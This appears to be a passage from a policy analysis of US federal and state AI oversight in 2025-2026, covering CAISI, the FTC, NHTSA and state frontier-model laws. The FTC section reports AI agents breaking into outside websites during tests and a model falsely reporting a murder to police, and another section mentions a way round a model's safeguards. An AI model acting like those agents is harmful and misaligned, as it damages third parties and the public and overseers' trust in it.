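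The bill's legal protection may matter more than its funding, because an administration could no longer abolish or redirect the centre by instruction alone. The bill would also require a study of whether CAISI should leave NIST. Some lawmakers have discussed moving it out of the Commerce Department altogether, because that department's main purpose is economic growth. A broader draft by Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan would have CAISI license private auditors of AI models. Frontier developers would have to hire one of these auditors but could ignore its recommendations.

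Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told Obernolte in July that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give CAISI more resources. Both statements count against the simple explanation that the industry and its allies in government are keeping CAISI short of money. But CAISI cannot order a company to do anything, so OpenAI risks little by supporting it. A request for a well-funded regulator would be stronger evidence.

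### Staff, and the competition for them

In February 2025, unnamed sources told Axios that NIST was about to dismiss 497 people, including all of its probationary employees. According to Axios' *NIST prepares to cut AI Safety Institute, CHIPS staff*, this meant the AI Safety Institute was "gutted". The institute's director had left earlier that month, and none of its staff had gone to the international AI summit in Paris.

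That figure was only a plan, and it covered all of NIST, including its large semiconductor programme. The institute had a reputation for technical talent in 2026, so it clearly kept or rebuilt a capable team. It also seems to have avoided the next round of cuts, during the government shutdown of October 2025. Axios' *Trump firings could derail AI action plan* reported fewer than 40 layoffs at NIST, in two programmes unrelated to testing frontier models, and a judge temporarily blocked the layoffs.

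Those layoffs also affected the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the Commerce Department's export controls. The bureau lost staff who dealt with Silicon Valley and answered companies' questions about compliance. Eight months later, the department used the bureau's powers against Anthropic.

Pay is a longer-lasting problem than layoffs. Kratsios told the July hearing that people who can test AI models could easily earn more in the private sector. He wanted CAISI to attract them for short "tours of duty" in government. That would help with recruitment, but it would also create a revolving door, since many of them would come from AI companies and go back to them.

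CAISI's funding has shrunk relative to the companies it competes with for staff. In December 2024, $10 million was 1 percent of Anthropic's revenue run rate. It was 0.11 percent by the end of 2025 and 0.012 percent by the end of October 2026. None of the proposed increases would restore the earlier ratio.

| Yearly sum | Origin | Share of Anthropic's run rate, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Appropriations, fiscal 2024 to 2026 | 0.012% |
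| About $15 million | Appropriation plus half of a two-year loan | 0.019% |
| $20 million | H.R. 9363 | 0.025% |
| $27 million | Administration's request for fiscal 2027 | 0.033% |
| $100 million | Obernolte's estimate | 0.12% |

If the centre's budget had grown as fast as Anthropic's sales, it would now be $810 million, almost as much as the administration requested for all of NIST. That would be a strange target for a body that tests a handful of models.

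The number of developers is a better guide to the institute's workload than revenue. The institute began with agreements to test models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and by May 2026 it also had agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. On a flat budget of $10 million, the money per developer fell from $5 million to $2 million, or to $3 million with the loan. CAISI also had to evaluate Chinese models. Its resources therefore fell by perhaps half relative to its work, which is serious but a much smaller decline than the comparison with revenue suggests.

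### Changes of director in 2026

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became CAISI's director in April 2026. The White House removed him four days later. It asked him to resign when it realised he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report that the trade publication MeriTalk summarised.

Christiano, who came from OpenAI, kept his job, which suggests that the White House objected to Anthropic in particular. The comparison is not exact, because a director has more power than the head of a technical team. One could defend the decision as a precaution against capture, since Burns would have been in charge of testing his former employer's products. In February, Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company tried to keep them out of autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos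 AI models*).

Chris Fall, an Energy Department official in Trump's first term, replaced Burns but resigned in July after about three months. Arvind Raman, a mechanical engineer whom the Senate had confirmed in May as head of NIST, took over as acting director and still held both jobs in November. An acting director who also runs a much larger agency has limited time to defend the centre in arguments inside the government, which were frequent in 2026.

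### The end of published evaluations

On 1 May 2026, CAISI published an evaluation of V4 Pro, a model by the Chinese company DeepSeek. On 9 June, the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in the centre, and CAISI stopped publishing evaluations.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected in a letter to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Budd (2026) argued that published findings help researchers and companies learn from one another. He also pointed out that CAISI had revealed security flaws in DeepSeek's models, so American businesses knew to avoid those models. He accepted that the security agencies had an important role, and asked only that CAISI be free to publish "to the extent possible". Members of Congress asked about the silence again in August, and in November the centre had still not resumed publication. The White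 House did not answer specific questions about the centre from the Associated Press, whose story ABC News carried.

Two months before the instruction, the administration had requested a budget increase that included about $5 million for "research and publishing of evaluations of frontier models". This suggests it changed its mind suddenly, most likely because of the models that appeared that spring. Anthropic had said its Mythos model was too dangerous to release widely because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software.

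Secrecy is partly justified in such a case, because a detailed report on what a model can break into could help attackers. But CAISI could still publish its main conclusions without the details.

Industry pressure explains the ban less well. The ban spares American developers some embarrassment, but it also protects their competitor DeepSeek, whose models were the subject of both evaluations that Budd cited. A company trying to steer the centre would more likely have asked it to keep publishing about Chinese models but not American ones.

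### The executive order of 2 June 2026

A week before the news about publication, Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which put security agencies in charge of assessing frontier models. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to lead two pieces of work.

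The first was a classified way of measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. A model above a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", and the director of the NSA decides which models qualify. The order requires the director to consult certain officials on this decision, but not NIST. NIST has a consulting role in designing the process, but CAISI does not appear in the order.

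The second was a voluntary arrangement with developers. A company can ask whether its model is covered. If it is, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as operators of power grids. The company and the government choose those partners together. The order states that nothing in its section on this arrangement authorises compulsory licensing of AI models.

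There is some direct evidence that people close to the industry influenced these terms. Trump had been due to sign an earlier draft on 21 May but refused a few hours beforehand, reportedly because David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had concerns. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a note by the lobbying firm BGR, the draft would have allowed 90 days of government access instead of 30, and some in the industry had wanted 14. The signed version also routed NIST's advice through the commerce secretary. In the note, BGR's Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, called the result a "minor win" for the industry because the rest of the order was much the same.

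With two-thirds less time, testers are more likely to have to stop with questions unanswered. Before this order, however, the government had no general claim on unreleased models, so 30 days is still a gain if developers take part.

The move to the NSA also has some merit, because the agency has far more experience of cyberattacks than CAISI and knows what foreign governments are attempting. If it tests models well, the government as a whole may understand them better, even though its public testing institute has a smaller role. But the order deals only with cyber risks, so biological and chemical weapons risks remain mainly CAISI's responsibility. The public also learns nothing from classified tests. The Congressional Research Service noted that the order provided no new money and did not make clear which bodies should do the technical work.

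CAISI kept some of its role. Transformer wrote that CAISI would reportedly have a "crucial" role in the voluntary standards, and by October the centre had some part in testing models under the new framework.

### Export controls without a public finding

The government acted much more forcefully on 12 June, ten days after the order, when Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Fable 5 is built on Mythos, with safeguards to block its hacking abilities. The rule covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at such short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

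The dispute began when an American company told senior officials that researchers had found a way round Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique unlocked Mythos's abilities in only one case. It also believed the technique would work on other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the government had not acted against. Kahn quotes Anthropic's view that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through an open process set out in statute and based on technical facts.

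CAISI existed to answer questions such as how widely the technique worked and on which models. It apparently tested the model a few days before Anthropic switched it off, and officials briefed Fall on what the model could do. But according to Transformer, the decision came out of a contest to influence Trump among Sacks, the White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, the treasury secretary Scott Bessent, business leaders and, to a lesser extent, Lutnick. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic the following Monday. CAISI could not publish its results, so nobody outside the government could check Anthropic's claims against them.

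On 26 June, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the rule for Mythos 5. The same day, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request. The Commerce Department ended the restrictions on 30 June, after 18 days, as recorded in Digital Policy Alert's *United States government adopted export control directive to suspend access* (2026).

The legal basis was weak in several ways. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by a commercial law firm, explains that the department had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. The department had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which implies that it lacked that power. The letter applied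 to all foreigners, but it relied on a rule about foreign military intelligence aimed at countries such as China and Russia. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter.

The government did not publish the letter or its reasons. According to *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (Just Security, 2026), the Commerce Department often sends such private letters to chip exporters, but the breadth of this one was unprecedented. The secrecy makes it hard to tell whether the government was responding to a danger or punishing a company it disliked. The Pentagon had already declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, which supports the second explanation. Others thought Anthropic had invited the controls by advertising how dangerous its models were. The former Trump official Dean Ball said he could not tell whether the motive was a legal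 campaign against Anthropic or extreme caution about national security.

In this episode, the government took two of the AI industry's most advanced products away from their users even as the industry boomed, whereas regulators are usually said to weaken in such periods. The government still had the power to withdraw products, but that power had become less connected to the body with the technical knowledge to guide its use.

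### Closer to the White House

Reports that the centre was moving closer to the White House began by October, when the news website The Information reported a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials there. They would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, a Reuters summary. Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre about six months earlier, which makes it less likely that the White House simply seized it from him. The Information's sources were serving officials at the White House and the Commerce Department, while the Associated Press relied on two former officials for its November story. Because their sources differed, the two accounts support each other.

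A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need for the change. The events of June partly support this. CAISI did its tests, but the people making the decision worked elsewhere and listened to others. Testers who report directly to those people may have more influence.

Critics worry about what happens when a test result is unwelcome. In the Associated Press story that ABC News carried, Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, said that the administration was treating model safety as a security matter for the executive to decide in secret, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Trump's newer AI appointments also suggest a focus on security, since he chose his intelligence director to lead his Super Intelligence Force. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, questioned what the government's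 own testers are for if it encourages the largest companies to test their own models or hire outside evaluators.

A testing body can be close to government and still have some independence. UK AISI's chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI, yet developers still publish the institute's findings. CAISSI could be just as close to government and face fewer doubts about its honesty if the White House let it publish again, because outsiders could then compare its results with the British ones.

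## US federal agencies that can enforce the law against AI products

CAISI can test models only by agreement, but several older agencies have legal powers over AI products in their own fields. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) covers most consumer products, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) covers cars, and the Food and Drug Administration covers medical devices. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has few powers over companies, but it helps them defend against attacks, including those that use AI. All four lost staff after President Trump returned to office in January 2025. If the government was cutting staff everywhere, those losses are poor evidence that the AI boom weakens oversight, and cuts aimed at AI oversight would be better evidence.

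### The Rytr order

The clearest example of an agency giving something up for the sake of AI is a small case involving Rytr, which sells an AI writing assistant. In September 2024, the FTC accused Rytr of giving customers the means to deceive people, because its tool could produce detailed product reviews from very little input and some users had generated thousands of them. Rytr settled, and in December the FTC banned it from offering any service that writes reviews.

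In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told the FTC to review its earlier investigations and orders, and to change or cancel any order that would "unduly burden AI innovation". The FTC cancelled the Rytr order on 22 December, eleven days after Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. This was the agency's first action under the plan, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*.

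The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* gives two reasons for setting aside the order against Rytr. The first is that Rytr had not broken the law. The original complaint did not claim that Rytr knew of any deception, or even that anyone had published a fake review, and the tool had honest uses, such as drafting a review for a customer to edit. The second is that the order burdened innovation. This reason depends on the first, because an order that corrects no violation does the public no good that could justify a burden.

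Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, made the legal argument in September 2024, before Trump's election, when he voted against the complaint. He wrote that the same theory would condemn anyone who makes pencils or typewriters. He might well have wanted to cancel the order even without an AI boom. But the plan covered only burdens on AI, not weak orders in other industries, so the review targeted AI oversight even if canceling this order was justified.

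The practical loss was limited. The FTC made it harder for itself to pursue a toolmaker without evidence that the company knew of the misuse, but it can still pursue people who post fake reviews and companies that lie about what their AI can do. It cited its January 2025 order against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer", as an example of the cases it would continue to bring.

### Two commissioners out of five

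Congress gave the FTC five commissioners with seven-year terms and allowed the president to remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025, Trump dismissed the two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without alleging any of these. He told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

Slaughter sued, but the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against her in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026. Six of the nine justices held that the protection from dismissal was unconstitutional. They reasoned that writing binding rules, investigating companies and taking them to court are executive tasks, so the president must be able to control the people at the FTC who do them. They also argued that freeing an agency from the president often just makes it more obedient to Congress. They overruled what remained of a 1935 precedent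 that had protected FTC commissioners, but left open whether the Federal Reserve is different.

The dismissals were not specifically about AI. Members of at least eight independent agencies sued over their removal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*. But the ruling still affects AI oversight. In the Rytr case, Ferguson was in the minority and could read the confidential file, vote against the complaint and publish his objections, which the FTC adopted a year later. Ferguson and Mark Meador have been the only commissioners since another Republican left, so no Democratic commissioner can examine their cases and publish a dissent.

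Dismissal at will also makes political pressure harder to detect, because a commissioner who can be fired at any moment has a reason to guess what the president wants, even if no one gives an instruction. At a Senate hearing in April 2026, Ferguson denied that the White House had asked him to take up or drop any case, but said he had discussed policy questions with White House advisers (Lima-Strong, 2026, *Senators Press FTC Members on Independence from Trump at Hearing*).

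### The FTC's money and staff

The FTC's staff peaked at 1,292 in fiscal 2024 and fell to 1,225 the next year, according to the agency's figures. Its budget fell about 10 percent, from $425.7 million in fiscal 2025 to $383.6 million in fiscal 2026, which was the amount the FTC had requested. PYMNTS reported that Ferguson told a House committee the agency had hired "radically" more people than it could afford, and that he wanted to reduce staff to about 1,100. The FTC had about that many employees in 2019.

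AI does not seem to have been the reason for the FTC's cuts. In its *Fiscal Year 2026 Congressional Budget Justification*, the FTC planned to remove 51 of 600 posts in competition work but only 32 of 583 in consumer protection, which handles deceptive AI products. For fiscal 2027, the FTC asked Congress for $426.7 million and 1,183 staff, which would reverse the budget cut. Ferguson attributed the increase to the cost of lawsuits and the need for antitrust staff, according to MLex (2026).

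While its budget shrank, the FTC also gained a new duty involving AI. It enforces the requirement in the Take It Down Act of 2025 that online platforms remove intimate images, including AI-generated ones, published without the subject's consent.

### The investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they tested companion chatbots and protected children who used them. It can demand such information for a study without suspecting a violation. It used this power again in October 2026 to ask nine companies how they use personal data to set prices and gig workers' pay. Both remaining commissioners voted for these orders, according to the National Law Review's *FTC Launches Personalized Pricing and Compensation 6(b) Study* (2026).

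Ferguson told senators in April 2026 that the FTC must "not become the general all-purpose AI regulator". That summer, however, the agency opened an investigation into Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. It confirmed the investigation on 30 September, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. Reuters called it the first official American enforcement action over AI agents that had got out of control, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. Some had broken into outside websites during tests, and one of Anthropic's models had falsely reported a murder to the Philadelphia police.

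On 14 October, the FTC sent both companies demands of about 50 pages each for documents about safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on 26 October, the day the company was pitching its shares to investors. By early November, the FTC had not accused either company of breaking the law.

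The FTC's general powers do not fit these incidents well. To call a practice unfair, the FTC must show that it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers that they cannot reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh. The FTC cancelled the Rytr order partly because the complaint had not shown such an injury. The victims of the escaped agents were mostly organisations, not the developers' customers. A deception case might be easier, for example if a company advertised safeguards it knew did not work. That may be why the FTC wants the marketing material.

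Ferguson's argument about pencils would not help the developers much, because they were running the agents themselves in the tests. In September, he told Reuters that the logs showed the systems were following instructions, not acting on their own. If so, it is easier to assign responsibility to the company that gave the instructions.

It is harder to judge whether the investigation shows that the FTC is working properly or taking political direction. Anthropic warned investors that it expected disproportionate government scrutiny, and Curi thought the demand for testimony appeared to confirm this. The administration had already fought the company over military uses of its models and briefly restricted two of them. Ferguson also co-chairs a working group that Trump created, which has ordered all AI companies to report safety incidents immediately. But OpenAI received the same kind of document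 demand, and the FTC says people at other companies must testify too. It would be fairer to judge the agency's motives by comparing the penalties it eventually seeks for similar conduct at different companies.

*FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reported that the investigation also covers METR, a non-profit evaluator. METR had analysed incidents for both developers, so the FTC may only want its records. But if outside evaluators expect to be investigated, fewer may agree to examine incidents, and the government has little capacity to replace them.

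### Self-driving cars

NHTSA laid off 4 percent of its staff in February 2025 (Laing, 2025, *U.S. auto safety agency that’s probing Tesla cuts 4% of staff*). Counting buyouts, it was losing about 10 percent, or 70 to 80 people, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk's DOGE reportedly cuts staff at agency*. It reportedly lost half of its small self-driving safety team. The Department of Government Efficiency, Elon Musk's group for shrinking the federal government, made the cuts while NHTSA was investigating the driver-assistance software of Musk's company Tesla.

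The losses have a more ordinary explanation than Musk's obvious conflict of interest. NHTSA's layoffs were part of a government-wide removal of probationary employees, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Highway safety agency cuts 4% of its staff*. The agency had set up its automation office only in 2023, so many of the office's staff were still on probation, according to *NHTSA Self-Driving Safety Staff Hit by DOGE Cuts* from All Global News, a little-known website. In a team that small, a few departures could make up half the staff. Still, NHTSA said it had kept its critical posts, which suggests that someone judged the lost posts not to be critical. The agency had grown by 30 percent under President Biden and was still larger after the cuts than before that growth.

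NHTSA's rule changes were more clearly aimed at the technology. Since 2021, companies have had to report crashes involving automated driving and driver assistance. Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla had criticised this requirement and that watchdog groups feared the new administration would abolish it. In April 2025, the government kept the requirement but loosened it, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner. Companies now had five days instead of one to report a serious crash, and no longer had to report a driver-assistance crash whose only serious consequence was a towed car. Investigators would still hear about deaths, but would receive fewer reports of minor crashes that could reveal a fault early.

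That June, the NHTSA promised faster exemptions for automated vehicles that do not meet safety standards, for instance because they have no steering wheel, in *U.S. Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Streamlines Exemption Process* (2025). Some of those standards make little sense for a car without a driver, so faster exemptions can simplify regulation. But they also give staff less time to review each application unless the agency hires more people.

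Meanwhile, the number of robotaxis was growing fast. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, said it had about 1,500 vehicles in May 2025, and its recall that December covered 3,067. If the self-driving team stayed at half its former size, each member had about four times as many Waymo vehicles to oversee in December as a member of the full-size team would have had with the May fleet. NHTSA still investigated both Waymo and Tesla. Waymo's recall followed an NHTSA investigation into robotaxis that passed stopped school buses, and in October 2025 the agency opened another into the self-driving software in about 2.9 million Teslas.

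### Medical devices and cyberattacks

The Food and Drug Administration also dismissed probationary staff in February 2025, including people who reviewed medical devices that use AI. Within about a week, it asked some of them to come back. In March, the health department announced that it would cut about 3,500 more jobs at the agency to save money, but said the cuts would not affect reviewers of drugs, devices or food. Reviewers rely on other staff, so the cuts could still slow them down.

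Device makers had a commercial reason to want the reviewers back, because the agency must check many new devices before they can go on sale, and the companies' fees help pay for that work. American carmakers, by contrast, certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, so new models can still go on sale if NHTSA has too few specialists. A boom may therefore lead companies to support staff who approve products, but not staff who investigate them afterwards.

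CISA lost about 1,000 people in 2025, roughly a third of its staff. In its budget proposal that May, the White House said the agency should return to its core mission and criticised its earlier work on misinformation, which the administration regarded as censorship. That reason was unrelated to AI, and the AI Action Plan called for more from CISA, including a centre through which companies could share warnings about AI-related threats. In June 2026, Trump also gave the agency a role in assessing frontier models, but no new money.

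Taking on more duties with fewer people is harder for CISA when attackers are also using AI. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) describes a surge in AI-enabled cyberattacks and predicts that the new Democratic majorities in Congress will ask how much the cuts have weakened CISA's ability to detect them. The law firm does not measure that effect, and a count of attacks would not show it, since attacks could rise even if the agency were fully staffed.

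### Cuts aimed at AI and cuts across the government

| Agency | Lost | Kept or gained | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC: orders | The Rytr order | Power over deceptive AI products | No violation; burden on AI innovation |
| FTC: independence | Commissioners' protection from dismissal | Its legal powers | President's priorities and constitutional authority |
| FTC: budget | About 10 percent | New duty on intimate images | Earlier hiring was unaffordable |
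| NHTSA: staff | Reportedly half of the self-driving team | More staff than before Biden's expansion | Government-wide removal of probationary staff |
| NHTSA: rules | Some crash reports | The main reporting duty | Removing barriers to innovation |
| Food and Drug Administration | About 3,500 jobs under the March 2025 plan | Some dismissed device reviewers | Saving money |
| CISA | About a third of its staff | Role in assessing frontier models | Return to core mission |

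The government cited AI or automated driving as its reason for loosening rules or withdrawing an order. It gave other reasons for the losses of money and staff, most of which began within months of a change of president. On this evidence, the change of government explains the staff cuts better than the AI boom does, but the boom, or the hope of prolonging it, helps explain the looser rules.

Stated reasons can be incomplete, as Musk's role at NHTSA suggests. A boom can also make a general staff cut more harmful without anyone intending it. Agencies that oversee a fast-growing technology set up new teams, which contain many people on probation. If a government then dismisses probationary staff everywhere, it loses an unusually large share of the people who understand the newest products.

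## US state AI laws and the attempts to override them

Congress has never passed a general law on AI safety, so most American rules written specifically for AI come from the states. They enacted 145 AI-related laws in 2025, over 50 percent more than the year before, according to figures from the tracking firm MultiState reported by S&P Global. Many of these laws cover a single use of AI, such as chatbots or faked images. California and New York have gone further and regulated frontier models, and Colorado has regulated software that helps make decisions such as who gets a job. All three states ended up with lighter rules than legislators had first approved. Since 2025, the Trump administration has also tried to override many state AI laws.

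### What legislators approved and what became law

| Bill | Who must comply | Main duties before release or use | Outside audits | Enforcer | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Developers of models costing over $100 million to train | Shutdown ability and safety plan before training; safety tests | Yearly | Attorney general | 10% of the model's computing cost, 30% for repeats |
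| California SB 53 (2025) | Frontier developers, mainly those with over $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model | None | Attorney general | $1 million |
| New York RAISE Act (as passed, June 2025) | Developers spending over $100 million on training | Safety plan; no release if the risk is unreasonable | In earlier drafts | Attorney general | $10 million, $30 million for repeats |
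| New York RAISE Act (final, 2026) | Frontier developers, mainly those with over $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model | None | Attorney general, with a new state office | $1 million, $3 million for repeats |
| Colorado SB 24-205 (2024) | Developers and users of "high-risk" systems | Impact assessments; reasonable care to prevent discrimination | None | Attorney general | Consumer-law fines |
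| Colorado SB 26-189 (2026) | Developers and users of software that materially influences important decisions | Documentation and notice | None | Attorney general | Consumer-law fines |

California's SB 1047 would have barred developers from training a model until they had a way to shut it down fully, according to Digital Trends' *California governor vetoes expansive AI safety bill*. It would also have made them legally liable for harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He called its requirements "stringent" and worried about the burden on the state's leading AI companies, Michigan Public (2024) reported. He also objected that it covered only the largest models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

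The burden on companies seems to explain Newsom's veto better than his second objection does. That objection would justify a broader law, but SB 53, which he signed exactly a year after the veto, also concentrates on the largest developers. It requires less of them than the vetoed bill did.

SB 53 mostly requires developers to write, publish and follow their own safety rules. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the law protects employees who raise concerns. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 1047 as the stricter version.

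Encode and Economic Security California Action campaigned for SB 1047 and, with the Center for AI Safety's campaigning arm, called its veto a setback in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). The California Legislature's official analysis of SB 53, *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), lists both groups as sponsors. This is good evidence that a bill had to impose lighter duties to pass. SB 53 looks weak next to the vetoed bill, but it strengthened oversight, because California previously had no way to make a frontier developer report an incident.

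In New York, the governor can agree to sign a bill the legislature has passed if legislators promise to amend it afterwards. Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to either replace the whole text of the RAISE Act with California's law or veto it, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Andrews attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. A political group with AI industry money campaigned against Alex Bores, one of the bill's sponsors, when he ran for Congress. Hochul signed the act in December 2025 and the agreed amendments the following March.

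The most important loss was the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which would have let the attorney general argue in court that a release was itself illegal. Under the final law, she can act mainly when a developer fails to publish, report or keep its promises. The fines also shrank, to a maximum of $3 million for a repeat violation. Anthropic takes in that much about every 20 minutes at its October 2026 run rate.

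Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* says the changes may make it easier for large developers to comply in several states. Revenue is also easier to establish than the cost of training a model. But a company can spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training before it sells much, and it would escape most of the duties until its revenue was high enough.

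New York's legislators kept some of what they wanted. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, whereas California normally allows 15 days. The state is also setting up an office to receive the reports, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The deal weakened the duties in the bill but created a new body to oversee them. That office may learn about a danger sooner than California does, although it has less power to stop one than the original bill offered.

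Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signed the replacement for the state's 2024 AI law on 14 May 2026. According to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), the new law removes the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination and relies instead on notice, record-keeping and human review. Health providers, insurers and lenders get special accommodations. The new law is stricter in one respect, because it voids contract terms that would make someone else pay for a company's own discriminatory use of the software (Holland & Knight, 2026).

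Technology companies had said the 2024 law would drive business out of Colorado. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* describes several years of negotiation between them and groups that wanted more consumer protection. Even the law's original sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, later called it "pretty aggressive" and said he might have been ahead of his time, according to CBS News (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, objected that the replacement dropped important safety and testing requirements.

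Colorado's 2024 law never took effect. Legislators postponed it from February to June 2026, and Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop it, with the Justice Department's support. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April. The state rewrote the law before any court decided whether it was valid. The lawsuit probably sped up the rewrite but did not start it, because legislators had been trying to revise the law since 2024.

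All three governors were Democrats, as were the legislative majorities that passed the bills, so a change of party does not explain what happened in these states. Industry pressure and the fear of losing investment explain it better, and Charles Lindblom would have expected Newsom to worry about California's AI companies. By the same reasoning, though, California should have been among the last states to regulate frontier models, and it was the first. Bills on most subjects are also weakened before they become law, so three diluted bills do not show that AI companies had unusual power.

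### Stricter laws in Illinois and California

Illinois went further than New York or the original SB 53. Its frontier safety law, SB 315, requires yearly outside audits from 2028 to check whether a company follows its own safety plan. California followed in September 2026 with SB 813 and AB 1405. In their original 2025 versions, SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models, much as Dean Ball has proposed, and AB 1405 would have made AI auditors enrol with the state.

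Critics object that the AI industry backed California's new measures, which is a reason to examine them carefully but does not show that they are weak. Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, says in Saxena (2026), *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, that both large developers and safety advocates support disclosure and outside audits. A developer may want an audit to reassure customers, or because it expects to find a lenient auditor.

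Much therefore depends on who chooses and pays the auditor. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, told a panel that his state is considering how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies do both (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, told the same panel that legislators must first define what an audit would measure. Without a standard, an auditor could truthfully confirm that a company had followed its plan even if the plan was useless.

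### A moratorium and an executive order

Pre-emption means a national law or policy overrides state laws. Its supporters in Congress first tried to attach it to bills that were very likely to pass. In 2025, they put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into the main budget bill. The Senate removed it that July by 99 votes to 1, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The margin exaggerates the opposition, because Ted Cruz, the moratorium's chief supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it once he had lost. But the opposition did include a Republican, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who had done much to defeat it. A second attempt, through the annual defence bill, failed later that year.

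On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an executive order instead. Only Congress can actually pre-empt state laws, as Roll Call's *What to watch from Trump's national AI standard* (2026) points out, so the order works indirectly. The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sets out the steps:

1. The attorney general creates a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court, for example because they interfere with trade between states.
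2. The Commerce Department lists "onerous" state laws within 90 days and refers some of them to the task force.
3. States on the list lose access to part of a federal broadband fund, as far as the law allows. Other agencies consider attaching similar conditions to their grants.
4. The Federal Communications Commission considers a national reporting standard for AI models that would override state ones, and the FTC explains when its own ban on deception does so.
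5. White House advisers draft a law for Congress. It must leave alone state rules on child safety, most rules on data centres, and the states' own use of AI.

The grant conditions could weaken an oversight body without changing its powers. A state with an existing unwelcome law could still receive a grant if it signed a binding agreement not to enforce it during the funding period.

The administration carried out the order slowly. The Justice Department set up its task force in January 2026, but by May the Commerce Department's list and the work of the two commissions had stalled, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* (2026). About $21 billion of the broadband money was on hold pending guidance on how states could spend it and which states might be ineligible. The guidance was due in March, but members of Congress (2026) complained in June that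 states still did not have it.

On 1 July, the FTC voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on its proposed statement. The administration argues that when a state makes a developer change a model's truthful answers, it is ordering the developer to deceive people, which federal law forbids. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to override state law. Even if one accepts the administration's theory, it has a gap, because a requirement to test software for discrimination does not by itself require false answers. The proposal singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which the state had already repealed, as Sequeira (2026) reports in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*.

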